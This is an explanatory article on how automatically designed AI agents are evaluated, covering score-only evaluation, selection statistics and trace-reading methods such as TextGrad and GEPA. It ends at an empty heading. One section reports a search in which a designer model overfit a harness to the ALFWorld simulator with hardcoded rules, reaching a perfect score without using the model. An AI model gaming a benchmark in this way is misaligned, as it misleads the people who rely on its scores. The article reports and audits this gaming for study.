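# Evaluating automatically designed agents with execution traces and subjective judgments

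## How agents are designed automatically, and where evaluation comes in

Automated design of agentic systems is a field of machine learning research in which one AI system, the designer, builds and improves others. The designer proposes an agent, called a candidate. A test program runs the candidate on a set of tasks and returns the results to the designer, which then proposes another. The evaluation function is the procedure that takes a candidate and returns information about its quality. It limits the whole process because the designer can improve only what the function reveals. If the function returns only a percentage, the designer can rank candidates but has to infer why one beat another.

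Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named the field in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. In one paragraph near the end of the paper, they criticised their own evaluation function for being expensive and missing much of what happens when an agent runs.

### Agents, harnesses and traces

An agent is a language model together with the code, prompts and tools that let it carry out a task in several steps. Researchers had not agreed on a definition in 2024, as Hu and colleagues noted, but a short formula has since become common. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states it as "Agent = Model + Harness", and the textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same equation. The harness is everything in the agent except the model, including the system prompt, the tools and their descriptions, the memory, the loop that controls when the model is called again, and any automatic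 checks that run before or after those calls.

In most of this research, the model's weights stay fixed and the designer changes the harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness around the same model.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and an execution trace is the detailed log of that run. Here is an invented trace from an agent asked to add up a shop's March sales.

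1. Prompt: the task, with an instruction to reply with a single number.
2. Model output: a plan to open the sales file and add up the last column.
3. Tool call: read the file march_sales.csv.
4. Tool result: rows 1 to 200, then a notice that the file has 612 rows and that the tool has cut off the rest.
5. Model output: the sum of the 200 rows.
6. Final answer: 18,450.
7. Check: expected 57,210. Failed.

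This run scores zero for accuracy, just as it would if the model had opened the wrong file or made an arithmetic mistake. With the trace, a designer can find the cut-off in line 4 and change the harness, for example by raising the tool's limit or adding a sentence to the prompt about truncated files. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which deals with agents that control robots, compares such a log to the stack trace a programmer reads after a crash, because both connect a failed outcome to the operations before it. The log is a little less helpful here, since nothing in line 4 raised an error and readers have to work out for themselves that the trouble started there.

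A trace also differs from an outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript (Anthropic's word for a trace) ends with the statement that the flight has been booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### The three parts of a design problem

Hu and colleagues described agent design as an optimization problem with three components: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

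The search space is the set of agents that the designer can express. Promptbreeder, an earlier system, rewrites only the text of prompts, so it can't produce an agent with a different workflow. Hu and colleagues chose about the largest space available by having the designer write agents as Python code. Because Python can express any computation, that space contains in principle every possible combination of prompts, tools and control flow. They also chose code because people can read it and language models have been trained on a lot of it.

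The search algorithm determines which designs in the search space to try next. It must balance refining designs that already work with trying unfamiliar ones. Some earlier projects searched with reinforcement learning, while others had a language model produce one new version after another.

The evaluation function assesses a candidate on the relevant objectives, and the paper's examples include performance, cost, latency and safety. But the function commonly measured only the candidate's accuracy on a set of validation questions.

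Lee and colleagues later wrote the goal as a formula, which helps to show where information goes missing:

H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task, τ is the trace that results when a fixed model with harness H attempts it, and r is a function that scores the trace. E is the average over tasks and runs, and H* is the harness with the highest average score. The function r reduces each entire trace to one number, and averaging reduces those numbers to a single scalar score, so a designer cannot tell from the score what happened in the runs.

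A later survey with the same title, Madžar and Mekterović's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, covers the literature from 2022 to 2026 and also treats agent design as a search problem.

### Meta Agent Search

To demonstrate the idea, Hu and colleagues built an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. They supplied a framework of under 100 lines of code for basic operations such as querying a model and formatting prompts. The designer, GPT-4, only had to write a single function that takes a task and returns an answer.

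The search starts from an archive of known agents. In most experiments these were hand-designed, such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before answering, and Self-Refine, where the model criticises its own answer and tries again. At each iteration the designer receives the archive, a description of the domain and an instruction to maximise the performance metrics by proposing "interestingly new agents". It outputs its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code.

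The designer then goes through two rounds of self-reflection. In the first, it compares its proposal with the archive, judges whether the idea is new, and looks for bugs and possible improvements. In the second, it checks the code again using a list of typical implementation mistakes. After both rounds, the candidate runs on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times. The program then stores the candidate and its score in the archive, and the next iteration begins with the longer archive. The search ran for 25 iterations on ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, and for 30 on each of four question-answering benchmarks.

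The designer thus judged quality by performance figures. It also had the code of the earlier agents, and the evaluation gave it a little text in the form of error messages when something crashed. But if a candidate ran without errors and got 70 of its 128 validation questions wrong, the designer learned nothing about those 70 beyond their effect on the average. Whoever writes the evaluation function decides how much a designer learns. In the instructions for their published code, Hu and colleagues list changing that function as the first step in applying the method to a new domain.

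The main result was on MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems in many languages. With every agent running on GPT-3.5, the best agent from the search answered 53.4% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent, in which several model instances debate the answer. The gap was similar in reading comprehension but smaller in graduate-level science, where the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, each with an uncertainty of about three points. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so these numbers are of historical interest.

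It is less clear that the designer learned much from its archive. The maths search reached 67.5% when it started with an empty archive, well above its result when it had hand-designed agents to build on, although the starting agents helped in the other three domains. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this directly by rerunning the loop on the same four benchmarks and varying which part of the archive went into the designer's prompt. When the designer received every earlier agent with its scores, as in the original, the chosen agents averaged 52.2 on held-out questions. The average was 55.9 when it received only the seven agents from the starting library, so that nothing carried over between iterations, and 55.2 when it received the seven best agents so far.

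Each figure averages three runs with considerable spread, so the order of the last two is probably not meaningful. Still, a growing record of designs and scores did not help the designer. This may be because a score carries little information about why a design worked, or because a long prompt full of mediocre designs is distracting, and the experiment does not show which.

### "More Intelligent Evaluation Functions"

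This is the heading of the paragraph in which Hu and colleagues criticised their own approach. It stands in a list of directions for future work and makes four claims about evaluation:

- Running candidates on an evaluation set and using only the numerical results is expensive.
- The same practice misses a lot of information.
- A promising remedy is to let the designer analyse detailed running logs, which are rich in information about how agents succeed and fail, and so help with debugging and improvement.
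- Many tasks call for subjective assessment and have no ground-truth answer, so the field needs new evaluation functions for them.

The paragraph then ends on a separate wish, for searches that cover several domains at once and might yield better generalist agents.

For the suggestion about logs, it cites *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhou et al., 2024), an attempt to learn an agent's prompts, tools and workflow together. For subjective tasks, it cites *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024), which presents a platform that ranks language models by human preference, and *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024), which describes an automated pipeline for machine learning research whose outputs can't be graded against an answer key.

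These claims come without experiments, and they depend on one another less than the shared heading implies. Most of the money went on running the candidates, so reading the logs afterwards saves money only if a better-informed designer needs fewer candidates to arrive at a good one. An appendix on costs mentions expected savings from more sophisticated evaluation functions but gives no mechanism. The loss of information happens after the runs have been paid for, when the evaluation function discards what they produced. Subjective tasks raise another difficulty, since they have no score until somebody decides how to make one.

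### Selecting a candidate and deciding what to change

In a design loop, evaluation determines which candidates are kept and guides the designer in changing them. Meta Agent Search used the same score for both, though error messages also guided the changes.

A numerical score is useful for selection because the loop has to rank the candidates, and traces alone do not provide a ranking. For the comparison to be fair, candidates have to face the same tasks under the same scoring rule, with enough runs that luck does not decide the result. Revising an agent requires at least a decent guess at why it failed. A scalar score shows whether an agent succeeds but rarely which flaw in its design made it fail, as *ADIAS* (2026), a paper on designing agents for interactive tasks, points out. Human developers have the same problem. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of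 Google describe teams that watch a benchmark score move by a few points "and have no idea why it changed". They recommend supplementing the full benchmark with small behavioural checks, such as whether the agent runs the validator after editing a build file.

The two jobs are easiest to tell apart in a method for improving an agent's prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary metric μ, which gives each output a number between 0 and 1. It extends this to a feedback function μ_f, which returns both a number and text, such as a compiler's error message or the rubric items that an answer failed. Much of this text already exists. For example, a test system for code has to compile and run a program to score it, and normally discards the messages this produces.

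GEPA also divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. It runs an existing candidate on a few tasks from the feedback set and passes the traces, scores and text to a language model, which rewrites one of the prompts. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA runs it on the selection set and records only the scores, so the language model never receives traces from that set. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

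Lee and colleagues, whose designer reads traces at far greater length, instead use one search set for both the traces that the designer studies and the scores that decide between candidates. They keep a held-out set untouched until the final test. Sharing the search set gets more use out of each run, but it carries the risk that the designer can tailor an agent to the tasks used to score it. Overfitting happens with small task sets in any case, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports it for automatically designed agents chosen on small validation sets. A held-out set can't prevent overfitting during the search because it exposes the problem only afterwards.

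Anthropic gives developers similar advice. It says it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took", since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of. To understand a failure, it tells developers to read the transcript, which can also show that the agent was right and the grader wrong.

Between the two jobs, a search must choose which existing agent to revise next, and the one with the highest score may not be the best choice. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled four pools of agents from earlier searches and revised the agents in each pool with the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement in any of the four pools. To avoid relying only on the highest average score, GEPA picks its next starting point from candidates that did best on at least one task,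 even if their overall average is unremarkable.

All of these methods assume that somebody can score the runs. When a task has no correct answer, there is no score for selecting between agents, and the trace doesn't end with a "passed" or "failed" from which a designer could work backwards.

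## What a single score costs and what it leaves out

Hu and colleagues complained that purely numerical evaluation is expensive and misses information. The two complaints need separate evidence, because fixing one problem would not fix the other.

### The bill for a search

The number of runs in a search is the number of candidates times the number of tasks times the number of repeats. On the ARC puzzles, Hu and colleagues ran 25 candidates five times on each of 20 puzzles, for 2,500 runs. In maths, reading comprehension and the multi-subject benchmark MMLU, they ran 30 candidates once on each of 128 questions, for 3,840 runs per search. The best ARC agent they found writes five solutions, collects four reviews of each and revises each one three times before making a final decision, so a single run can take about 40 model calls.

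Their appendix reports that one search plus evaluation cost about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other domains. More of the ARC cost probably came from the final test than from the search, since they tested every discovered agent five times on each of 60 held-out puzzles, which added 7,500 runs.

Models have become much cheaper since 2024, but searches have grown. *VideoEvolve* (2026) searched for a harness that finds the moment in a video matching a description. The search had 60 slots for proposals and made 217,767 calls to the model under test, roughly 3,600 per slot. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a full search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, used 2.9 billion input tokens and took 22 hours. Quotas can matter more than prices. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) describe tuning a coding agent at JP Morgan Chase by switching optional features on and off. One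 pass through an 89-task suite used about 1.5 million tokens, so their allowance of 2.2 million per working day limited them to one pass a day.

Some of this computation can be avoided without richer feedback. *Task-CoEvolve* evaluates candidates on an adaptively chosen fifth of the tasks, which cut the 2.9 billion tokens to 579 million and halved the search time, but lowered the final score by 1.1 points. A random fifth took even less computation, because it included many easy tasks that finish quickly, but the resulting agent scored another 3.3 points lower.

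A search also has to earn back its cost. El and colleagues wrote the total cost of a designed agent as C₀ + n·C, where C₀ is the one-off cost of designing it, C is the cost of answering one question and n is the number of questions. They then looked for the n at which a correct answer from the designed agent becomes cheaper than one from the best hand-designed agent in their starting library. Suppose the library agent costs c per question and gets a share a of them right, while the designed agent gets a share A right. The break-even point follows from their definition:

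n = C₀ / (A·c/a − C)

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, no break-even point exists. So the search pays off only if accuracy rises by a larger factor than the running cost. The designed agents cost more to run. They broke even on only two of the four benchmarks, reading comprehension and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions. They never broke even in maths, even though the best design strategy raised held-out accuracy from 38.4% to 53.5%.

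Both break-even points came from searches in which the designer saw only the starting library and none of its own earlier candidates. El and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation only suits tasks where somebody can check answers reliably, because it counts a wrong answer only as wasted money. For anyone harmed by wrong answers, the break-even point would come earlier.

Repeated attempts with the starting harness can solve more tasks than a search for a better harness that uses the same number of attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the results over three models. A single attempt with the starting harness solved 68.2% of tasks. When the model made five attempts with that harness and picked its own best answer, it solved 72.3%. Using the five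 attempts to search through successive harnesses solved 67.4%. The gap was wider when the methods could use each task's own unit tests for feedback and selection, with repeated attempts solving 82.0% and the searched harness 69.7%.

The comparison favours repeated attempts because it uses unit tests. One success in five is enough when a test can identify it, but an agent in ordinary use seldom has such a test. Five rounds is also a short search compared with the 25 or 60 candidates tried elsewhere. A good harness can also be reused on many later tasks, while repeated attempts must be run again for each one, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues weaken this argument by finding that the searched harnesses carried over poorly to held-out tasks. The exception was long games. On the interactive puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, revising the harness for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by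 80%, which they attribute partly to the detailed feedback that games give during play. Their designer saw summaries of earlier runs as well as scores, so the poor results on Terminal-Bench are evidence that harness search in general may not be worth the expense, not only search guided by scores alone.

### How many runs a difference needs

Suppose one candidate solves 50% of all possible tasks of some kind and another solves 55%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each candidate then needs about

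n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

independent runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% level and the 80% chance, the middle term is the variance of one run of each candidate added together, and the divisor is the square of the gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of runs.

With 128 runs per candidate, the chance of detecting this difference is about one in eight. Giving 1,560 runs to each of 30 candidates would take 46,800 runs, about twelve times as many as Hu and colleagues used in a maths search. Statistical significance is a strict standard for a search, though, because a search can still succeed after some wrong choices. After 128 runs each, the better of these two candidates would have the higher score nearly four times in five.

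Evaluators can save runs by giving both candidates the same tasks, because then only the tasks on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the better candidate alone succeeds on 10% of tasks and the worse one alone on 5%, about 460 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference. Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. Five runs on each of 20 puzzles average out the model's randomness, but the sample is still only 20 puzzles, and an agent that happens to suit them will score well however often it runs.

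A single pass through 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points for an agent that solves 70% of them, so published gaps of 1.1 or 3.3 points, like those in *Task-CoEvolve*, mean little unless they are based on many repeats.

### The best of thirty equal candidates

Now suppose that 30 candidates all have a true success rate of 50%, and that each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the 30 is on average 2.04 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 56%, which is 6 points too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard errors for the best of 10 to 2.5 for the best of 100.

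A standard error of 3 points requires about 280 runs per candidate. With 128 runs, the standard error is 4.4 points, and the expected overstatement of the winner's score rises to 9 points. The overstatement is smaller if the candidates truly differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real.

El and colleagues' results fit this pattern but don't prove it. When their designer saw only the starting library, the agent that scored best on the questions used for the search averaged 60.0 on those questions and 55.9 on held-out ones. Almost all of the drop came from MMLU (76.3 to 67.8), maths (56.2 to 51.8) and science (35.2 to 31.3), while reading comprehension showed none. Selection bias would cause a drop, but the search questions may also have been easier in some subjects, and the averages aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

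Sengupta and Wang ran five configurations proposed by their automated search on all 89 tasks, and these passed 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18. Usage counters in the agent then showed that in two of the five, the ones with 15 and 19 passes, the features that were nominally on had never operated. Both were in effect the plain agent with everything switched off, which had passed 15 tasks in its own test, yet the one with 19 passes had the highest score of any configuration in the study.

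Luck also inflates another common measure, the number of tasks that at least one candidate solves. Sengupta and Wang count 81 such tasks out of 89, while their best hand-tuned configuration solves 17, and they interpret the gap as room for a better search. Some of it may be, but if every configuration had the same 15% chance of solving each task, at least one of ten runs would succeed about 80% of the time, so a large gap would appear even among identical agents.

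In a design loop, an inflated score can also harm later candidates, because it goes into the archive and the designer may base its next candidates on an agent that was merely lucky.

### What an average discards

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty pass/fail results can therefore carry up to 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million patterns. Their average can take only 21 values, from 0/20 to 20/20, so it carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

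Twenty pass-or-fail results can carry at most 20 bits, and their average at most about 4.4. The results carry less if the tasks all test the same skill, since a few results then predict the rest. The average carries less if middling scores are more common than extreme ones. For 20 fair coin tosses, the average carries about 3.2 bits. The gap between the two limits widens with more tasks. With 128 tasks, the results can carry up to 128 bits and their average up to about 7.

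Suppose two hypothetical agents attempt the same 20 bookkeeping tasks. Ten tasks ask for one entry in a very long file, and ten ask for a total from a short file. Agent A reads long files correctly but does arithmetic without a calculator, so it passes the first ten tasks and fails the rest. Agent B has a calculator, but its file tool cuts off after 200 rows, so it passes only the ten tasks with short files. Both score 50%, but A needs a calculator and B needs a higher row limit. An agent with both repairs might pass all 20.

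A table of results for each task would show that the two agents fail on different tasks. Making one takes no extra work, because the test program already fills it in before averaging. El and colleagues used such tables to compare their designed agents and found that the agents tended to succeed on the same questions, so combining them would gain less than you would expect from the number of agents. Finding the missing calculator or the row limit, however, requires the log.

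### Logs that overturned a score

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score that meant very little. The designer, Claude Opus 4.8, used the Meta-Harness method to improve the harness around a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. After the search, the agent succeeded on 100% of the search set, but it never called the model. Its harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and contained a table of 47 objects and their usual locations, fixed patterns for parsing the task descriptions, and recipes such as going to the fridge to cool something.

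The score was accurate in that the program completed every task. But it was misleading as evidence about the agent, because the agent no longer included a working language model and its rules fitted one simulator. Ding and colleagues point out that held-out tasks from the same simulator may not expose this, because they can be constructed in the same way. The designer in this search could read every earlier trace, so a lack of logs was not the problem.

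To find out how common such gains are, they divided each improvement into three parts. They gave the original harness as much computation as the new one and attributed whatever it gained to extra computation. They then disabled the shortcuts they had found in the new harness and attributed the resulting loss to overfitting. The remainder is the most that could reflect a better design. An AI system looked for the shortcuts in the code, prompts and run records, and a person reviewed its proposals.

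Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 showed a significant gain on the search set. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. The overfitting figure is a minimum because it covers only shortcuts that the audit detected and could remove cleanly. In coding, most of the gain remained after subtracting both effects and may reflect real improvement. But in two of the coding cases where the audit found neither shortcuts nor extra computation, the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

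The counters in the JP Morgan agent revealed another kind of error, in which a low score led to the wrong conclusion about a feature. One feature wrote down lessons from failed tasks for use in later ones. The counter for lessons written looked normal, but the counter for lessons retrieved stayed at zero because the test system deleted each task's storage before the next task began. Another feature was supposed to predict the next tool call, but the program that ran the agent never invoked it. Sengupta and Wang write that reviewers, judging by the pass rate, concluded that both features "didn't help".

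A third feature did run, but it did harm. To save space, it replaced long tool outputs with summaries before they were cached, so the agent later retrieved summaries when it needed exact lines. The configuration with all three features passed 12 tasks, five fewer than the best manual configuration. The reasons for this loss were in the records of what the features had done, not in the score.

### When words teach faster than numbers

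These cases don't explain why the extra information in logs should reduce the number of candidates a designer has to try. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account, though it concerns learners in general rather than agent design in particular.

In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. A hidden hypothesis, which is a text description of the problem, determines the reward of every action and the feedback it tends to produce. The learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best action in every round.

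The learner uses a hypothesis verifier. It takes an action, the feedback on that action and a candidate hypothesis, and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Xu and colleagues compare the verifier to a unit test, because passing it shows only that nothing so far contradicts the hypothesis. In their example, the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. The feedback "match" rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two.

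The same is true of the failed run on the shop's March sales. The score of zero could be due to a wrong file, bad arithmetic or a file that was cut short. The trace rules out a wrong file and strongly suggests that the file was cut short. Checking the sum of the 200 rows would show whether the arithmetic was also wrong.

Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how much a learner can infer about rewards from a given kind of feedback. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. A reward counts as uncertain if two hypotheses fit that earlier feedback about equally well but predict clearly different rewards for the new action. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions is enough to predict the rewards of all the others. The measure extends the older eluder dimension, which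 applies to learners that observe rewards directly.

They work out the dimension for a solution of L steps with S options each, where only one sequence is correct. The last column gives the orders of magnitude for 5 steps with 10 options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
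| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 |

A combination lock with five dials of ten digits shows why. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a person may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If the lock also indicated the first wrong dial, the person could fix the dials one by one, with at most ten attempts on each. Most of the improvement comes from knowing where the first mistake is, even without knowing how to correct it.

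Xu and colleagues prove that if the feedback lets the verifier tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, learning from it is no harder, by this measure, than learning from the rewards themselves. They also give an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that fit the feedback badly. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the most promising prediction. They prove that its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, with some smaller factors, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the lock example, going from right-or-wrong feedback to the position of the first wrong step divides the dimension by 2,000 and this bound by about 45.

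The proofs need three assumptions:

- The learner can work out the reward of any action under a given hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
- It has a working verifier, meaning that it can tell which hypotheses the feedback contradicts.
- The feedback is unbiased. It may be noisy, but on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The theory tolerates small errors, but the guarantee fails if the feedback is biased or the learner misreads it, because HELiX may discard the true hypothesis and never reinstates discarded hypotheses. A persistent false explanation can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the lock keeps indicating dial 3 when dial 2 is wrong. The person will keep turning only dial 3 and never get in, whereas someone who ignored the indicator and tried every combination eventually would.

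In agent design, the advantage in the table depends on a person or model correctly inferring the first wrong step from the log, because a raw trace does not label it. In the practical version of HELiX, a language model acts as the verifier, and Xu and colleagues leave open how well current models can propose hypotheses that are faithful to past observations. In their tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX collected more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting. The dimension is also an incomplete measure of difficulty, because some problems with an infinite dimension are easy, for instance when the feedback immediately names the best action but reveals nothing about other rewards.

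### Where a score is enough

Scores reduce the risk of misreading, since nobody has to interpret a log to see that 60 is more than 50. They are also easy to compare. A program can sort 30 scores almost instantly, while comparing the outputs of 30 candidates in pairs takes 435 judgments for each task. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this quadratic growth in comparisons as one reason for avoiding large populations of candidates.

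A score is most useful when the designer has few options and all of them already exist. Sengupta and Wang had nine optional features for their coding agent, such as a cache, a memory and a step in which the model checks its own answer, which made 512 possible combinations. They first tuned the agent by hand, adding features that had worked well in published research. The plain agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4-nano, passed 15 of 89 tasks. Adding five features raised this to 17, but two later rounds of additions lowered it to 13 and then 12.

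Their automated method, HARBOR, applies Bayesian optimization to the same problem. It fits a statistical model that predicts the pass rate from the switch positions, then uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose which combination to test next, taking the cost of the test into account. The model gives each group of features its own effect and allows for some interaction between pairs of groups. HARBOR can learn from scores alone because each test gives information about several switches at once. If agents with the cache on do better on average than agents with it off, the cache probably helps, and the optimizer can use that result without an explanation for it. Before each test, a safety rule rejects combinations that seem likely to do much worse than the plain agent.

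HARBOR chose two features, a memory and a compressor for old conversation, and the agent passed 17 tasks. This equalled the best manual result with three fewer features. The search used the equivalent of about three and a half runs of the full suite, but it also started with data from the manual rounds. The two-task gain over the plain agent is not established, because Sengupta and Wang give a 90% margin of three tasks either way, and the standard formula for 17 passes out of 89 gives a margin of about six. The five configurations that HARBOR proposed averaged 16.6 passes. HARBOR may have been more useful in avoiding the harmful bundle that passed 12 tasks, a gap that Sengupta and Wang describe as at the edge of the noise but repeatable.

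Cheaper tests made the scores noisier. In another HARBOR run, every evaluation used the same eight tasks. The plain agent passed none of them, and three configurations with entirely different features tied for first with two passes each.

Even this search used more than scores. HARBOR also checks the usage counters and drops any feature that shows no activity in three tests. Without that check, it would have kept estimating the effect of switches that weren't connected to anything. In the winning pair, the memory never retrieved anything, so the compressor was the only active feature.

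The optimizer only had to choose among nine ready-made features. A designer that writes its own code could make an unlimited number of changes, most of them untried, so it cannot estimate the effect of each by switching it on and off. It would not learn from a score of 17 passes out of 89 that the summaries were going into the cache, or which line to move.

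## How a designing agent reads execution traces

A designer has to read logs to find the line that needs moving, and there may be too many to read in full. Lee and colleagues estimate that testing a single candidate can produce up to 10 million tokens of diagnostic material (a token is a word or part of one). Methods for reading traces therefore differ mainly in how much of this material they give the designer. The earliest methods passed on a few paragraphs of criticism, while some recent ones give it access to the whole archive.

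### Criticism passed back through the agent

In 2024, three groups adapted backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, to agents' prompts. Backpropagation measures the error at a network's output and works backwards to compute how each weight affects that error. Prompts have no numerical derivative, so the adapted methods use written criticism instead.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with an agent that makes two model calls, one to answer a question using a prompt and one to evaluate the answer. TextGrad asks a model how the answer should change in light of the evaluation. It then shows a model the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and asks how the prompt should change. One more call rewrites the prompt. For the agent that added up the shop's March sales, the criticism of the answer might be that the total covers only 200 of 612 rows,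 and the criticism of the prompt that it doesn't mention truncated files.

In a larger agent, TextGrad needs at most one extra call for each link between steps, and if a prompt is used in several places, it collects criticism from all of them. In one example, accuracy on a set of reasoning questions rose from 77.8% to 91.9% with a rewritten prompt. The new prompt tells the model to list every item with its quantity before adding them up. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their gradients a metaphor, and other researchers have since tested how well the metaphor fits.

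*Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhou, Ou and colleagues, 2024), which Hu and colleagues cited for their suggestion about logs, applies the same idea to an agent's tools and workflow as well as its prompts. A model first reads the entire trace and writes comments and a numerical score. It can do this without being given a correct answer, although the score is then only the model's opinion. A model then works from the last step to the first, criticising each step's prompts and tools based on the step's input, its output and the criticism of the following step. Further model calls edit the prompts, change, delete or create tools, and rearrange the steps.

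In such a chain, a mistaken criticism near the end of a run can distort the criticism of everything before it. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) avoids the chain with a Python library called Trace, which records how a program computed each intermediate result from earlier ones. The library discards whatever does not connect the adjustable parts to the output, then sends the rest to a model in one query together with the feedback.

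Cheng and colleagues argue for including this record because it can show which way to change a parameter. If an optimizer is given only the fact that x = 5 produces a loss of 9, it has no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower x. If the record also shows that the program computed (x − 2)², the optimizer can work out that lowering x will reduce the loss. The programmer decides how detailed the record is. The cause of a failure is hidden when the whole agent is treated as one operation, and hard to find when every low-level operation is listed, so Cheng and colleagues recommend about as much detail as a sketch on a whiteboard.

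### GEPA: learning from a few runs at a time

GEPA, the prompt optimizer that separates feedback from selection, also drops the step-by-step chain and instead has a model read a few runs and rewrite one prompt in a single call. It revises the agent's prompts in turn. For each prompt, the model receives the current wording, the inputs, outputs and reasoning of the step that uses it, the scores, and any text from the evaluator. GEPA instructs the model to write down any general strategy that worked and every specialised fact about the task, because the agent may not have access to those facts later. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates. It picks the next candidate to revise from this pool, and continues until it has used up its budget of runs.

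Questions in HotpotQA, one of the benchmarks, need information from several Wikipedia articles. The agent searches once, summarises what it finds and searches again. The original instruction for the second search was only to produce a query from the question and the summary. While GEPA was revising the prompts, the evaluator's text listed the relevant articles that the agent had not yet found. GEPA's prompt explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the missing article tends to concern something related or broader. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 69% after GEPA had revised the agent's prompts.

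The rule for picking the next candidate keeps the pool varied. For each task in the selection set, GEPA finds the candidates with the highest score. It removes any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It then draws from the rest at random, with chances proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best. Here is an invented pool:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
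|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.575 | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 25% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 25% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0% |

B has the highest average, but GEPA is twice as likely to revise A, which apparently has a good approach to the first two tasks.

This rule accounts for much of GEPA's success. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points. When Agrawal and colleagues changed the rule so that GEPA always revised the candidate with the highest average, the gain was only 6.1 points. GEPA also outperformed the earlier methods with GPT-4.1 mini on six benchmarks, raising the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad raised it to 59.1 and Trace's optimizer to 56.3. But TextGrad always revises its best candidate, so some of the gap between it and GEPA may come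 from that rule and not from how TextGrad handles traces.

GEPA learns from few runs. With Qwen3 8B, its total budget was 1,839 to 7,051 runs per benchmark, but most of those runs only produced scores on the selection set. It reached its best results after reading 79 to 737 runs.

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee et al., 2026) extends the loop from prompts to any text, including an agent's entire code. The developer writes an evaluator that returns a score and "side information", which can include error messages, timings, individual test results or images. Each revision still draws on only two or three examples, to keep the model from trying to fix everything at once. Starting from an agent that solved 32.5% of ARC-AGI puzzles with Gemini Flash, the search found one that solved 89.5%.

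### Meta-Harness: searching the whole archive

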